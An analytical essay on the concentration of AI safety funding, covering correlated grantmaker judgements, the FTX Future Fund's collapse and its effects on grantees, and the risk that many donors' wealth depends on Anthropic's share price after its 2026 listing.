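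Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how much AI safety funders' judgements agree, or a survey comparing their grantmakers' forecasts. Even a measurement of agreement wouldn't show whether the funders agree for good reasons or bad ones.

Suppose an evaluator's score for a project is

score = q + c + e.

Here q is the project's true quality, c is a mistake that all the evaluators make about it, and e is the evaluator's own mistake. If the three are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two evaluators' scores across many projects is

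(variance of q + variance of c) / (variance of q + variance of c + variance of e).

Variance in quality and variance in shared error raise the correlation equally. Suppose the variance of e is 0.4 and the other two variances add up to 0.6, so the correlation is 0.6. If all of the 0.6 comes from quality, the average score of a large group will be almost perfectly accurate, because the personal mistakes cancel out. If 0.2 comes from quality and 0.4 from shared error, the evaluators agree just as much, but the average score of even a very large group has a correlation of only about 0.58 with true quality.

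Palisade's funding could reflect either the quality of its work or beliefs its funders share. One donor also favours PauseAI US, so he clearly doesn't share all of Open Philanthropy's opinions, which makes his support some evidence of quality. But he may well share Open Philanthropy's basic picture of how AI could go wrong.

In a useful test, informed outsiders and evaluators from several funders would score the same applications, including rejected projects and close calls, before seeing each other's work. They would also forecast checkable results, such as whether a government institute will be using a group's tests in two years. Longview already writes numerical predictions for its grants, and Lightcone Commons already has different evaluators rank the same applications. A meeting like the strategy summit for which Chen wrote his questions would be an easy place to collect private forecasts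 before anyone spoke.

Once the results were in, the researchers could correlate the evaluators' errors instead of their scores. The formula for the effective number of donors would then give an effective number of judges. Twelve evaluators whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would be worth

12 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) ≈ 2.8 independent ones.

Even this would miss the most worrying kind of shared error, a false belief that still leads to correct forecasts. Suppose everyone believes that better tests make AI safer and correctly predicts that a government institute will adopt them. Those forecasts would be right even if the tests didn't make AI safer. To catch this kind of error, the panel would need to include some outsiders who doubt the theory and ask them why.

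## What did the FTX collapse do to AI safety funding?

At the end of February 2022, AI safety gained a funder with a similar scale and outlook to Open Philanthropy's. This was the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and three of his colleagues in the cryptocurrency business. The fund's team announced on the EA Forum that they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects and listed the safe development of AI first among its interests. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. When a reader asked what the fund would add, the team replied that their worldview was "very similar" to Open Philanthropy's but that they would try other ways of finding projects.

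The field's donors had financial ties to each other too. According to Semafor, Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, in its early days. The philanthropist Luke Ding lent it another $6 million in January 2018. The loans carried 43% interest. Tallinn, one of AI safety's main donors, therefore helped finance the business that made Bankman-Fried, another main donor, rich, though this doesn't show that Tallinn lost anything when it failed.

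The Future Fund let outsiders make many of its funding decisions by giving more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It also held an open call that drew over 1,700 applications. By mid-June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Who found the projects | Grants and investments | Total ($ million) | AI ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
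| Regrantors | 168 | 31 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 5 |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | 73 | 5 |

The team hoped that the regrantors would cover its blind spots, and in AI the regrantors made 60 of the 76 grants. Dividing the decisions this way may well have reduced the risk of everyone backing the same bad idea. But every regrantor's budget depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune, so a single bankruptcy could eliminate all of those budgets.

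### The bankruptcy

In November 2022, CoinDesk reported on close ties between FTX and Alameda. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, but the exchange had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of it to others, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

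The Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter just before the bankruptcy filing. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dates the resignation to 10 November. The team had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the businesses that funded their grants, Fortune (2022) reported, and believed the fund would not honour most of its current commitments.

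It is unclear how much the fund had paid out by then. The EA Forum's reference entry *Future Fund* puts the fund's grants at around $100 million in total, while the blog post *Risk neutrality in EA* gives $160 million in commitments. Unpaid grants could explain part of the gap, as could investments, which some counts may leave out.

### How much of the money was for AI safety?

In December 2022 the New York Times published a much larger figure, counting more than $530 million in grants and investments from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues to over 70 AI-related companies, laboratories and other recipients. But at least $500 million of this, about 94%, was an investment in Anthropic. FTX received shares in return, which its bankruptcy estate could sell to repay customers without asking Anthropic for anything.

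The philanthropic part was therefore around $30 million. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* gives the same figure for the Future Fund's AI safety money, and a separate estimate based on the fund's grant records is $32 million for February to August. The largest known grant was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit. Cornell University received $1.5 million for alignment research, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, received $1.25 million.

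Thirty million dollars was still a lot for this field, where three of the main funders together gave roughly $80 million in all of 2023. But the larger loss was probably money that the Future Fund had never promised to anyone. Groups had started or expanded in 2022, when they could reasonably expect a new funder to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some people had left their jobs because they expected a grant.

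### What happened to the grantees?

Researchers at leading universities did not receive money that the Future Fund had promised them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. Open Philanthropy later recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change their career plans. That figure excludes its grants to affected organisations, so it is only a small part of the rescue funding.

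Others had received their money but didn't know whether they could keep it. The people running a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover, or "claw back", some of its earlier payments to repay its creditors. American law often lets them reverse payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. They may also be able to recover gifts made in the two years before it if the company was insolvent at the time or meant to defraud its creditors. Grantees may have to repay even if they knew nothing about the fraud, because they gave FTX nothing of equal value in return.

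The mere threat of having to return grants could shorten the time a group could keep operating. Suppose a research group has $600,000 in the bank, half of it from the Future Fund, and spends $50,000 a month. Its money would last a year. If its lawyer advises it to leave the FTX money untouched, it has only six months, even though nobody has yet asked for any of it back.

Some researchers tried to return their grants before a court could order them to. In 2023, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the FTX estate was looking into $6.5 million given to the Center for AI Safety. Transformer also reports that Future Fund grants were clawed back, but gives no total.

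When Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, one reader suggested that it guarantee to cover their clawbacks. This might cost little on average and would save many people from worry and excessive caution. Another reader pointed out that insurance can attract lawsuits. The estate might not bother to sue a graduate student with no savings, but it would have more reason to if a wealthy foundation had promised to pay. Some grantees also felt morally obliged to return the money whatever the law required, and under a guarantee they would be deciding how much of Open Philanthropy's money to give back. Open Philanthropy said it didn't expect to offer guarantees, but it did accept applications from groups that wanted to set their FTX money aside for creditors.

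### Why did the shock reach other groups?

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but in November 2022 its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, announced that it would pause most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It would still honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants. He reasoned that if the Future Fund's grantees now needed support from elsewhere, Open Philanthropy would have many more projects to choose from and would have to turn down more of them.

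FTX's collapse could hurt even applicants with no connection to FTX. Suppose a funder has $100 million and usually receives $100 million worth of good applications. Another funder then collapses, leaving $50 million worth of equally good projects without support. The surviving funder can now pay for only two-thirds of the combined $150 million. If it judges everyone by the same standard, a third of its usual applicants also lose out.

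By January 2023 Open Philanthropy had a new standard, or "bar", for longtermist grants. Karnofsky explains how the staff set it in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-related funders, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and calculated how much it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.

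About 40% of Open Philanthropy's grants from the previous year and a half, by value, would definitely have cleared the new bar, and about 70% would have cleared it under some conditions. Karnofsky's best estimate was 55%. He added that the other 45% weren't necessarily bad grants.

The FTX collapse was one of several reasons Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants. Its own capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen, and more people were seeking grants. Its budget was also cautious, since spending on these causes would have had to roughly double to put it on course to use up the available capital within about 20 years. The higher bar therefore partly reflected a decision to save money for later projects, and a funder with the same fortune but less concern for those projects could have absorbed more of the shock.

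Some readers thought Open Philanthropy should do that and spend considerably more over the next year. One argued that the supply of people and ideas hadn't changed, so after a sudden loss of money the next dollar should do unusually much good. Another objected that it made little sense to sustain weaker projects for years if they might never attract funding, and suggested three-month grants to help people move on. A third idea was to ask the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most excited about, since they had already done much of the evaluation.

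The Future Fund's staff had thought much like Open Philanthropy's, which probably helped the stranded grantees, because many of their projects were ones Open Philanthropy might want to support. The Future Fund's team had even expected that, without the Future Fund, other funders would largely have paid for the best of its staff-led grants. If the two funders had disagreed about everything, Open Philanthropy's existing applicants would have faced less new competition, but the Future Fund's grantees could not have turned to Open Philanthropy for money.

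Total spending didn't collapse. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's funding for these causes to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked money. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million across all causes in 2022, and Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) reports that its annual giving had passed $750 million. Those totals include global health and other work, so AI safety groups could still have been worse off.

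It is also hard to trace the displaced applicants any further. In a discussion of the *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant said they had waited more than four months and sent two emails that went unanswered. The fund's managers apologised for a missed message and didn't blame FTX, though the delay could also fit with the remaining funders being overwhelmed.

### Damage to groups that took no FTX money

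Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, and 80,000 Hours had presented him as a good example. After FTX collapsed, journalists asked questions about the whole movement. Fortune wrote that the scandal mattered for AI because a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ties to effective altruism. *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?* (Van Zuylen-Wood, 2022) describes the director of the movement's New York group contemplating financial and reputational havoc.

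Critics also connected the scandal to AI safety. A month after the bankruptcy, Gebru (2022) complained in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that people were scrutinising effective altruism over FTX but paying too little attention to its influence on AI research. She believed the movement was creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Her argument didn't depend on FTX, though the scandal surely gave it a larger audience. The coverage shows that AI safety groups faced hostile attention, but not how many donors, recruits or officials turned away because of it.

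We can separate the causes of this harm by imagining two alternative histories. In one, FTX is an honest business that fails in a cryptocurrency crash. In the other, FTX commits the same fraud but is only one of 100 independent funders of equal size.

| Harm | Honest failure | Fraud by one funder in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised grants go unpaid | About the same | About 1% of the field's money |
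| Grantees repay or set aside old grants | Smaller, but still possible | Far fewer groups affected |
| Other funders raise their bar | About the same | Barely noticeable |
| Unconnected groups lose public trust | Much smaller | Possibly almost as large |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that the unpaid grants and the higher bar for grants came mainly from the concentration of funding, and both could have happened without a crime. The clawbacks resulted more from the fraud, although courts can also order the return of gifts from an honest company that was already insolvent. The loss of trust depended on both the fraud and a shared reputation, since a laboratory with no links to effective altruism could do similar research without having to answer for Bankman-Fried.

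The last row complicates the smallness argument, because the harm from a donor's scandal isn't necessarily proportional to her share of the funding. A donor who gives 1% of a field's funds but appears on magazine covers as its representative could seriously harm the rest of the field.

### Was Bankman-Fried a small donor?

In 2022 Bankman-Fried repeatedly defended something close to risk neutrality, even for very large fortunes. His April interview with 80,000 Hours described gambling $10 billion on an equal chance of $20 billion or nothing as madness for someone who wanted the money for himself, but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view. *Risk neutrality in EA* quotes this passage as an example of his views. The passage stops slightly short of full risk neutrality, since it recommends only that altruists be much more open to such gambles.

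A month earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, so long as the two Earths didn't affect each other. Cowen objected that anyone who kept playing would almost certainly end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that playing repeatedly might lead to an enormously valuable existence.

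For money, at least, his position depends on how much of a cause's funding the gambler supplies. Suppose returns are logarithmic and he can either double his whole contribution or lose it. If his share of the cause's funds is x and his chance of winning is p, he should accept only if

p × ln(1 + x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x) > 0.

| Share of the cause's funds | Chance of winning needed |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 50.3% |
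| 4% | 51% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% |

A 51% chance of doubling the money is therefore good enough only for someone who supplies less than about 4% of the total.

Bankman-Fried supplied far more than that. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) noted that $100 million a year would put the Future Fund at a similar level to Open Philanthropy. About 30% of the money Open Philanthropy had allocated by the end of 2022 went to its long-term causes. If the same was true of the $650 million it recommended that year, those causes received about $195 million, and the Future Fund's $132 million by June would be 40% of the two funders' total. Bankman-Fried's share of AI safety funding alone was probably lower, but $30 million from him would be 27% of the total even if everyone else had given $80 million.

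Bankman-Fried's share looks even larger when measured by his fortune. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) cites an estimate of $24 billion from earlier in 2022. Wiblin's later estimate implies that Bankman-Fried's favourite fields already had at most $15 billion, so if he had given $24 billion, he would have supplied over 60% of the combined total. Much of that wealth turned out not to exist, but he apparently believed it did when he was making his case for gambling.

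*Risk neutrality in EA* also argues that he was inconsistent. If each dollar does as much good as the last, a donor should give everything to the single best cause, but the Future Fund supported many. A risk-neutral donor can reasonably answer that diminishing returns justify supporting several causes. But diminishing returns also undermine the case for betting $10 billion, because the second $10 billion would go to weaker projects.

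### Did these views lead to the fraud?

Dustin Moskovitz wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it, and Fortune quoted him as writing that "Either is bad". The headline on Beaty and Gamboa's article turned this into a flat statement of blame. Fortune also mentioned critics who think effective altruism lets good ends justify bad means.

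Others rejected the connection. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who had advised the Future Fund, said that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' money, he had betrayed the movement along with everyone else (reported in Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist*). Karnofsky answered "No" when asked whether fraud could be justified if it raised huge sums for good causes. *Risk neutrality in EA* says that risk neutrality about money is dangerous but that it is a bit unfair to hold the movement directly responsible for the fraud.

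Nobody can tell from Sam Bankman-Fried's interviews whether his views about risk led him to steal, because many people hold similar views and don't steal. A taste for large gambles might still have made it easier for him to go from betting his own money to betting his customers'. But a consistent risk-neutral altruist would also have to count the customers' losses and the damage to every group that depended on his reputation. Within days of the collapse, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that the harm to FTX's customers and employees would probably outweigh the good its donations had done.

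## What if the donors' wealth comes from the same companies?

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it also became much poorer in 2022. Part of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune was still in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, which lost 64% of their value that year, according to the investor Rolfe (*david rolfe comments on meta platforms*). By early July, Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about 40% (Berger and Favaloro, 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*). Berger later put the loss for the whole year at almost half.

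Meta would have had to make up about three-quarters of the portfolio to cause a loss that large if nothing else in it had fallen. The rest of the stock market fell too, so Meta's share was probably smaller. The EA Forum post *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that Meta was a smaller part of the couple's holdings than some people seemed to assume.

### How a fall in share prices reaches grantees

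Berger and Favaloro describe an idealised way for a foundation to set its budget. The foundation lists every grant it could make over the next 50 years, from most to least cost-effective, and funds them in that order until the money runs out. The cost-effectiveness of the last grant funded is the bar for all the others. With fewer assets, the money runs out higher up the list, so the bar rises.

Some causes lose more funding than others when the bar rises. Suppose a charity that distributes mosquito nets would score 1,100 for its first $10 million and 1,000 for its second. (A score of 1,000 means that a dollar does 1,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.) A charity that looks for new malaria treatments might score 2,000 for its first $10 million but only 500 for its second, because it would struggle to find enough specialists to hire. If the bar rises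 from 950 to 1,050, the net charity loses its second $10 million, while the research charity loses nothing.

Open Philanthropy accordingly cut its planned 2022 support for GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million. AI safety research looks more like the search for malaria treatments, but that may not shelter it from cuts. A large part of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grants also fell below the higher bar it set in January 2023, though it is unclear how much of the increase was due to falling markets rather than to FTX's collapse or the growing number of applicants.

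GiveWell also expected less money from other donors that year, again because markets had fallen. Those donors could lose money at the same time as Open Philanthropy without consulting it or sharing any of its views.

Open Philanthropy's total giving rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, despite the fall in its wealth. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* compares its grants with Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and finds little correlation. Karnofsky thought public estimates of the couple's wealth were much too low, partly because they left out money already in foundations. Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's estimate looked "pretty close", apart from about $3 billion of foundation assets.

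A foundation that spends far less than it can afford has room to raise its budget even after losing half its assets. It has less room if it already spends at the rate it considers best. Using a rough model, Open Philanthropy estimated that rate at about 8–10% of remaining assets each year for the money it set aside for charities like those GiveWell recommends. At 9%, a foundation with $10 billion would spend $900 million a year, or $450 million after losing half its assets. So the calm of 2022 may not be a good guide to a crash that comes after funders have scaled up their spending.

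### What Anthropic's owners have promised

Much of the new money that AI safety groups hope for would come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at that price, according to the broadcaster KSL.

Employees can also pledge shares to charities they choose, and Anthropic matches those pledges with its own shares. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) reports that about half of the staff take part.

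In October Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund, to which it would give 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, points out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that such a company doesn't have to give anything away, whereas American foundations must give away 5% of their assets each year. Anthropic could also take the money back.

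Moskovitz and Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic. KSL reports that in 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they haven't named, to avoid profiting personally. But the nonprofit's wealth depends on Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic's share price has already varied widely. Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and the shares had fallen as low as $75.61 by 24 November, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. On 4 December they last traded at $126.00, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. The table shows the value of the main commitments at each price, in billions of dollars.

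| Commitment | Shares (million) | $75.61 (low, 24 Nov) | $83 (offer) | $111.50 (opening, 19 Nov) | $126 (4 Dec) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Co-founders' pledges | 1,350 | 102 | 112 | 150 | 170 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 | 64 | 71 | 95 | 107 |
| Company's match | 550 | 42 | 46 | 61 | 69 |
| Employees' own pledges | 240 | 18 | 20 | 27 | 30 |

The number of shares in the co-founders' pledges is the $112 billion divided by $83 a share. The number for employees is TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion divided by an assumed price of about $95 a share. Some shares may be counted twice because the co-founders are also employees. Together the rows come to about 18% of the company, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 20%.

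The co-founders' pledges gained $68 billion between the November low and 4 December, nearly 40 times what AI safety's main funders expected to give in all of 2026. (The range is a little wider if the all-time low was $73.85, the figure in finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). The pledges would then have been worth about $100 billion at the bottom.)

The Public Benefit Fund could vary even more than the share price, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50%. These additions are discretionary, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. UA.News puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, slightly below the 4 December price. If the board did add the shares, the two-thirds rise in the price from the November low to $126 would have more than doubled the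 fund, from $64 billion to about $150 billion.

Most of this money may never reach AI safety. The co-founders and employees can revoke their pledges until they transfer the shares, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Some shares may go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which the donor can recommend grants years later. There are also strong arguments for giving to other causes. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and the philosopher Peter Singer hopes the new wealth will do a lot to reduce extreme poverty.

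Even a small part of the co-founders' pledges could change AI safety funding, though. If 1% went to the field in one year, it would receive $1.7 billion at the December price or $1.0 billion at the November low. The field's main funders together expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

### How much exposure makes donors move together?

Donors don't need to have all their money in one company to share most of their risk. Suppose Anthropic's shares have a yearly standard deviation of 60%, while each donor's other assets have one of 20% and are unrelated to Anthropic or to anyone else's. If every donor keeps a fraction w of her wealth in Anthropic, the correlation between any two donors' results is

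(w × 0.6)² / [(w × 0.6)² + ((1 − w) × 0.2)²].

| Share of wealth in Anthropic | Correlation between donors | Effective number among 1,000 donors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A thousand donors who each keep half their wealth elsewhere would together carry almost as much risk as one such donor, because the Anthropic half causes most of the variation. The 60% and 20% figures are made up, and Anthropic hasn't traded for long enough to give reliable ones. But assuming the donors' other assets are unrelated is generous, so the true correlations could well be higher.

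The co-founders are near the extreme end. They sold nearly $2 billion of shares around the listing, about 1.4% of the roughly $140 billion they owned at the offer price. Some insiders could sell part of their holdings from the first day, and MarketBeat reports that Anthropic's finance chief sold 29% of his directly held shares on 27 November. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the price crashes before then, they will all lose money together, even those who would rather be cautious.

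Spreading donors' wealth across different AI companies may not reduce the risk much. Investors widely treat Anthropic as a proxy for the whole sector, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. AI shares fell sharply while Jensen Huang was briefly out as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and many rose again when he returned. In December, worries about OpenAI's revenue hurt other AI shares too. So the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, could easily have a bad year at the same time as donors who hold Anthropic stock.

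The expected donations are already affecting decisions elsewhere. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged to get more mobile phones so that it can reach more people if donations rise sharply. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio reasoned that a dollar is worth more now if a lot of money will arrive next year. That is sensible advice for someone with $10,000 and no AI shares. But if everyone spends early and the shares then crash, less money will be left just when many groups that have expanded need it.

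Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too much on any one funder. A group with 50 donors at Anthropic could follow that rule and still depend on Anthropic's share price.

### Would the money arrive when the field needs it?

Donors might want their wealth to rise and fall with AI. If AI advances quickly, AI companies will probably become more valuable, and safety work may become more urgent. This strategy is called mission hedging, which means holding assets that pay most when a cause most needs money.

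Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a field's donors have $1 billion. They can hold cash, or they can buy AI shares that will be worth $1.5 billion if progress is fast and $0.5 billion if it is slow. The average is $1 billion either way. If returns are logarithmic and money is equally useful in both cases, the shares are only as good as a certain

√(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ $0.87 billion,

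so the donors should hold cash. But suppose that any given percentage increase in funds does k times as much good when progress is fast. The shares are then the better choice if

k × ln 1.5 + ln 0.5 > 0,

which means that k must be above about 1.7. Someone who thinks that safety funding matters three times as much in a world of fast progress should therefore buy the shares, even though they offer no higher return on average.

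The hedge works only if the shares rise when progress is fast. With k still at 3, cash is better again if there is more than about a 24% chance that the shares instead fall when progress is fast and rise when it is slow.

The Straits Times lists competition from cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, among the risks to Anthropic's share price. If such models became as capable as Claude, Anthropic's donors could lose much of their wealth while dangerous abilities spread to many more people. Higher interest rates or a slowdown in building data centres could also lower the share price. Its fall of about a third in November and its later recovery seem to have had more to do with the stock market than with any change in the danger from AI.

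Donors also have to be able to use the gains. An employee whose shares triple in January can't use that money to help a safety group until spring if the lock-up lasts until then. A crash caused by slow progress could still do damage even if the need for safety work fell, because researchers who lost their jobs might not be available when progress picked up again.

Mission hedging is therefore a good reason for a field to hold some AI shares, especially if its other donors own few, but a much weaker reason for nearly everyone to hold them. The employees mostly own Anthropic shares because Anthropic paid them in shares, so there's no reason to expect the total to match what a careful hedger would choose.

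### Will shareholders fund the company's critics?

A law that slowed AI development might make the world safer but reduce the value of Anthropic's shares. Transformer quotes one EA Forum commenter's prediction that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. Holly Elmore's accusation against Coefficient is a version of the same worry.

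Even perfectly unselfish donors would face this conflict. At the offer price, an average co-founder owns about $20 billion of shares and has pledged $16 billion of it. If a critic's campaign lowered the price by 1%, he would lose $40 million of his own money, and the charities he planned to support would lose $160 million. He might turn the critic down to protect the charities. Moving the shares into a nonprofit doesn't solve this, because the nonprofit would have less to give if the price fell. A fair-minded donor would also count the good the campaign did, but that good is much harder to measure than a share price.

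This problem may be most awkward for groups that check Anthropic's safety claims. The company's February 2026 safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review such claims, and it requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works there and led the policy's development, has noted that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for potential reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares but gets half its budget from Anthropic's staff could still lose money after a damaging report. Even if no donor took offence, the report could shrink their donations by lowering the value of the shares they give.

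The co-founders also have unusual control over the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a plan in the company's draft listing documents for a majority of the seven to direct 50.1% of the votes on key matters. They could therefore decide both how Anthropic responds to a critic and whether the critic gets a large part of their philanthropic money.

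One reply is that people at Anthropic may sincerely disagree with its critics. Karnofsky argues for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down, and someone who already believed that would be more likely to take a job at Anthropic. This is a fair defence of the donors' honesty, but a group that wants a pause would be short of money whether the donors were protecting their shares or just thought a pause was a bad idea.

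A more hopeful reply is that the money has many owners. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half of them choose charities through the matching programme. A critic needs only a few to agree with her, and the company's match multiplies whatever they give. The Public Benefit Fund is less likely to help, because one company controls it and Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions. That rule stops Anthropic from buying political influence through the fund, but it also stops the fund from paying anyone to lobby for laws Anthropic opposes.

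Transformer published Elmore's accusation even though Coefficient is its main funder, which is slight evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But a published complaint does a funder little harm. A better test would be whether donors with large Anthropic holdings fund campaigns that could seriously reduce the company's profits.

### Is this another FTX?

Anthropic's donors own shares in a business with real customers, and MarketBeat reports that the company's revenue was $16.96 billion in its latest quarter. FTX, by contrast, had been misusing its customers' deposits. Kaufman makes the legal point that nobody would claw back donations employees had made from honestly earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

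But real revenue doesn't guarantee that the share price will hold. In late November the stock market valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, which makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth. Anthropic also has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments for computing and infrastructure, including about $70.7 billion due within a year. If growth disappointed, those commitments would make any fall in the share price worse.

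For a safety group, how a crash would differ from FTX's collapse depends on whether the money has already arrived. A group that received $5 million in cash before the crash could keep and spend it without asking a lawyer whether to set it aside. A group that had hired ten people because an Anthropic employee promised it $5 million in shares the following spring could still have to pay their salaries but receive a much smaller gift, and its other donors at Anthropic would also have less to give.

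## How much can these funders change together?

A funder can dominate a field without doing much to solve the field's problem. Suppose a foundation pays for 70% of research into a rare disease. Its decisions determine which laboratories stay open, but if none of them finds a treatment, the patients are no better off. Coefficient Giving similarly supplied roughly 70% of the specialist money for AI safety in 2025, but that share doesn't measure how much it and the other funders have changed the chance of an AI catastrophe.

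### The industry's money and the funders' money

AI safety's main funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 400 times as much that year. Their planned total was roughly $725 billion, according to figures the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported.

The comparison makes the funders look a bit weaker than they are. Data centres are very expensive, and many run ordinary cloud services, while a policy researcher needs little more than a salary.

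The gap with other kinds of philanthropy is much smaller. Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion. That was about 20 times AI safety's total for 2024, but five to eight times what AI safety's main funders expected to give in 2026. The gap could shrink further, since *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years. But even $20 billion over four years would be only 0.7% of what the four companies would invest in that time if they kept spending at the level planned for 2026.

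A small budget can still matter if it buys things that companies have little reason to buy. According to Observer, Cari Tuna told a Stanford audience that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to make sure it is deployed safely. If she is right, the companies' total spending is a poor guide to how much the funders can achieve, and what particular grants bought is a better one.

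### Graduates and safety tests

Coefficient supports MATS and BlueDot because new researchers often struggle to find mentors and early opportunities. Its account of the programmes' success doesn't include the size of these grants, but another funder, Jaan Tallinn, gave MATS $289,000 in 2025. The programmes could influence AI companies and governments through the people they train. BlueDot's former students include staff at the United Nations, the UK's AI institute and major AI companies.

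MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in the field, but people apply to MATS because they already want this kind of work. If 60% of alumni would have entered the field anyway, the programme changed the careers of only 20%. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's effect.

Coefficient also counts alumni working at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as a success. Someone who makes a model more reliable at one of these companies may reduce the risk, help the company sell a more powerful product, or both.

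The funders' influence on testing is easier to trace. Coefficient funded Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tests, and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to look for biological risks. Coefficient says that national AI safety institutes have adopted such tests and that both are used to test new models before release. With a shared test, a government can learn about a dangerous ability while there is still time to act.

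Without these grants, the institutes would probably have written or commissioned other tests, so the money may mostly have made tests available sooner. A test also does nothing unless someone acts on a bad result. Companies sometimes do. OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model in September 2026 after it looked too dangerous in testing, according to an Economist editorial republished by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. But the editorial doesn't connect that decision with any test these funders paid for.

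Redwood Research's work on controlling untrustworthy models may be a better example. Coefficient says that institutions like the UK AI Security Institute now do similar work. If philanthropists' early support helped persuade a government to spend its own money on the idea, the grants had a larger effect than their size suggests. But other researchers might have arrived at the idea a little later.

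### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

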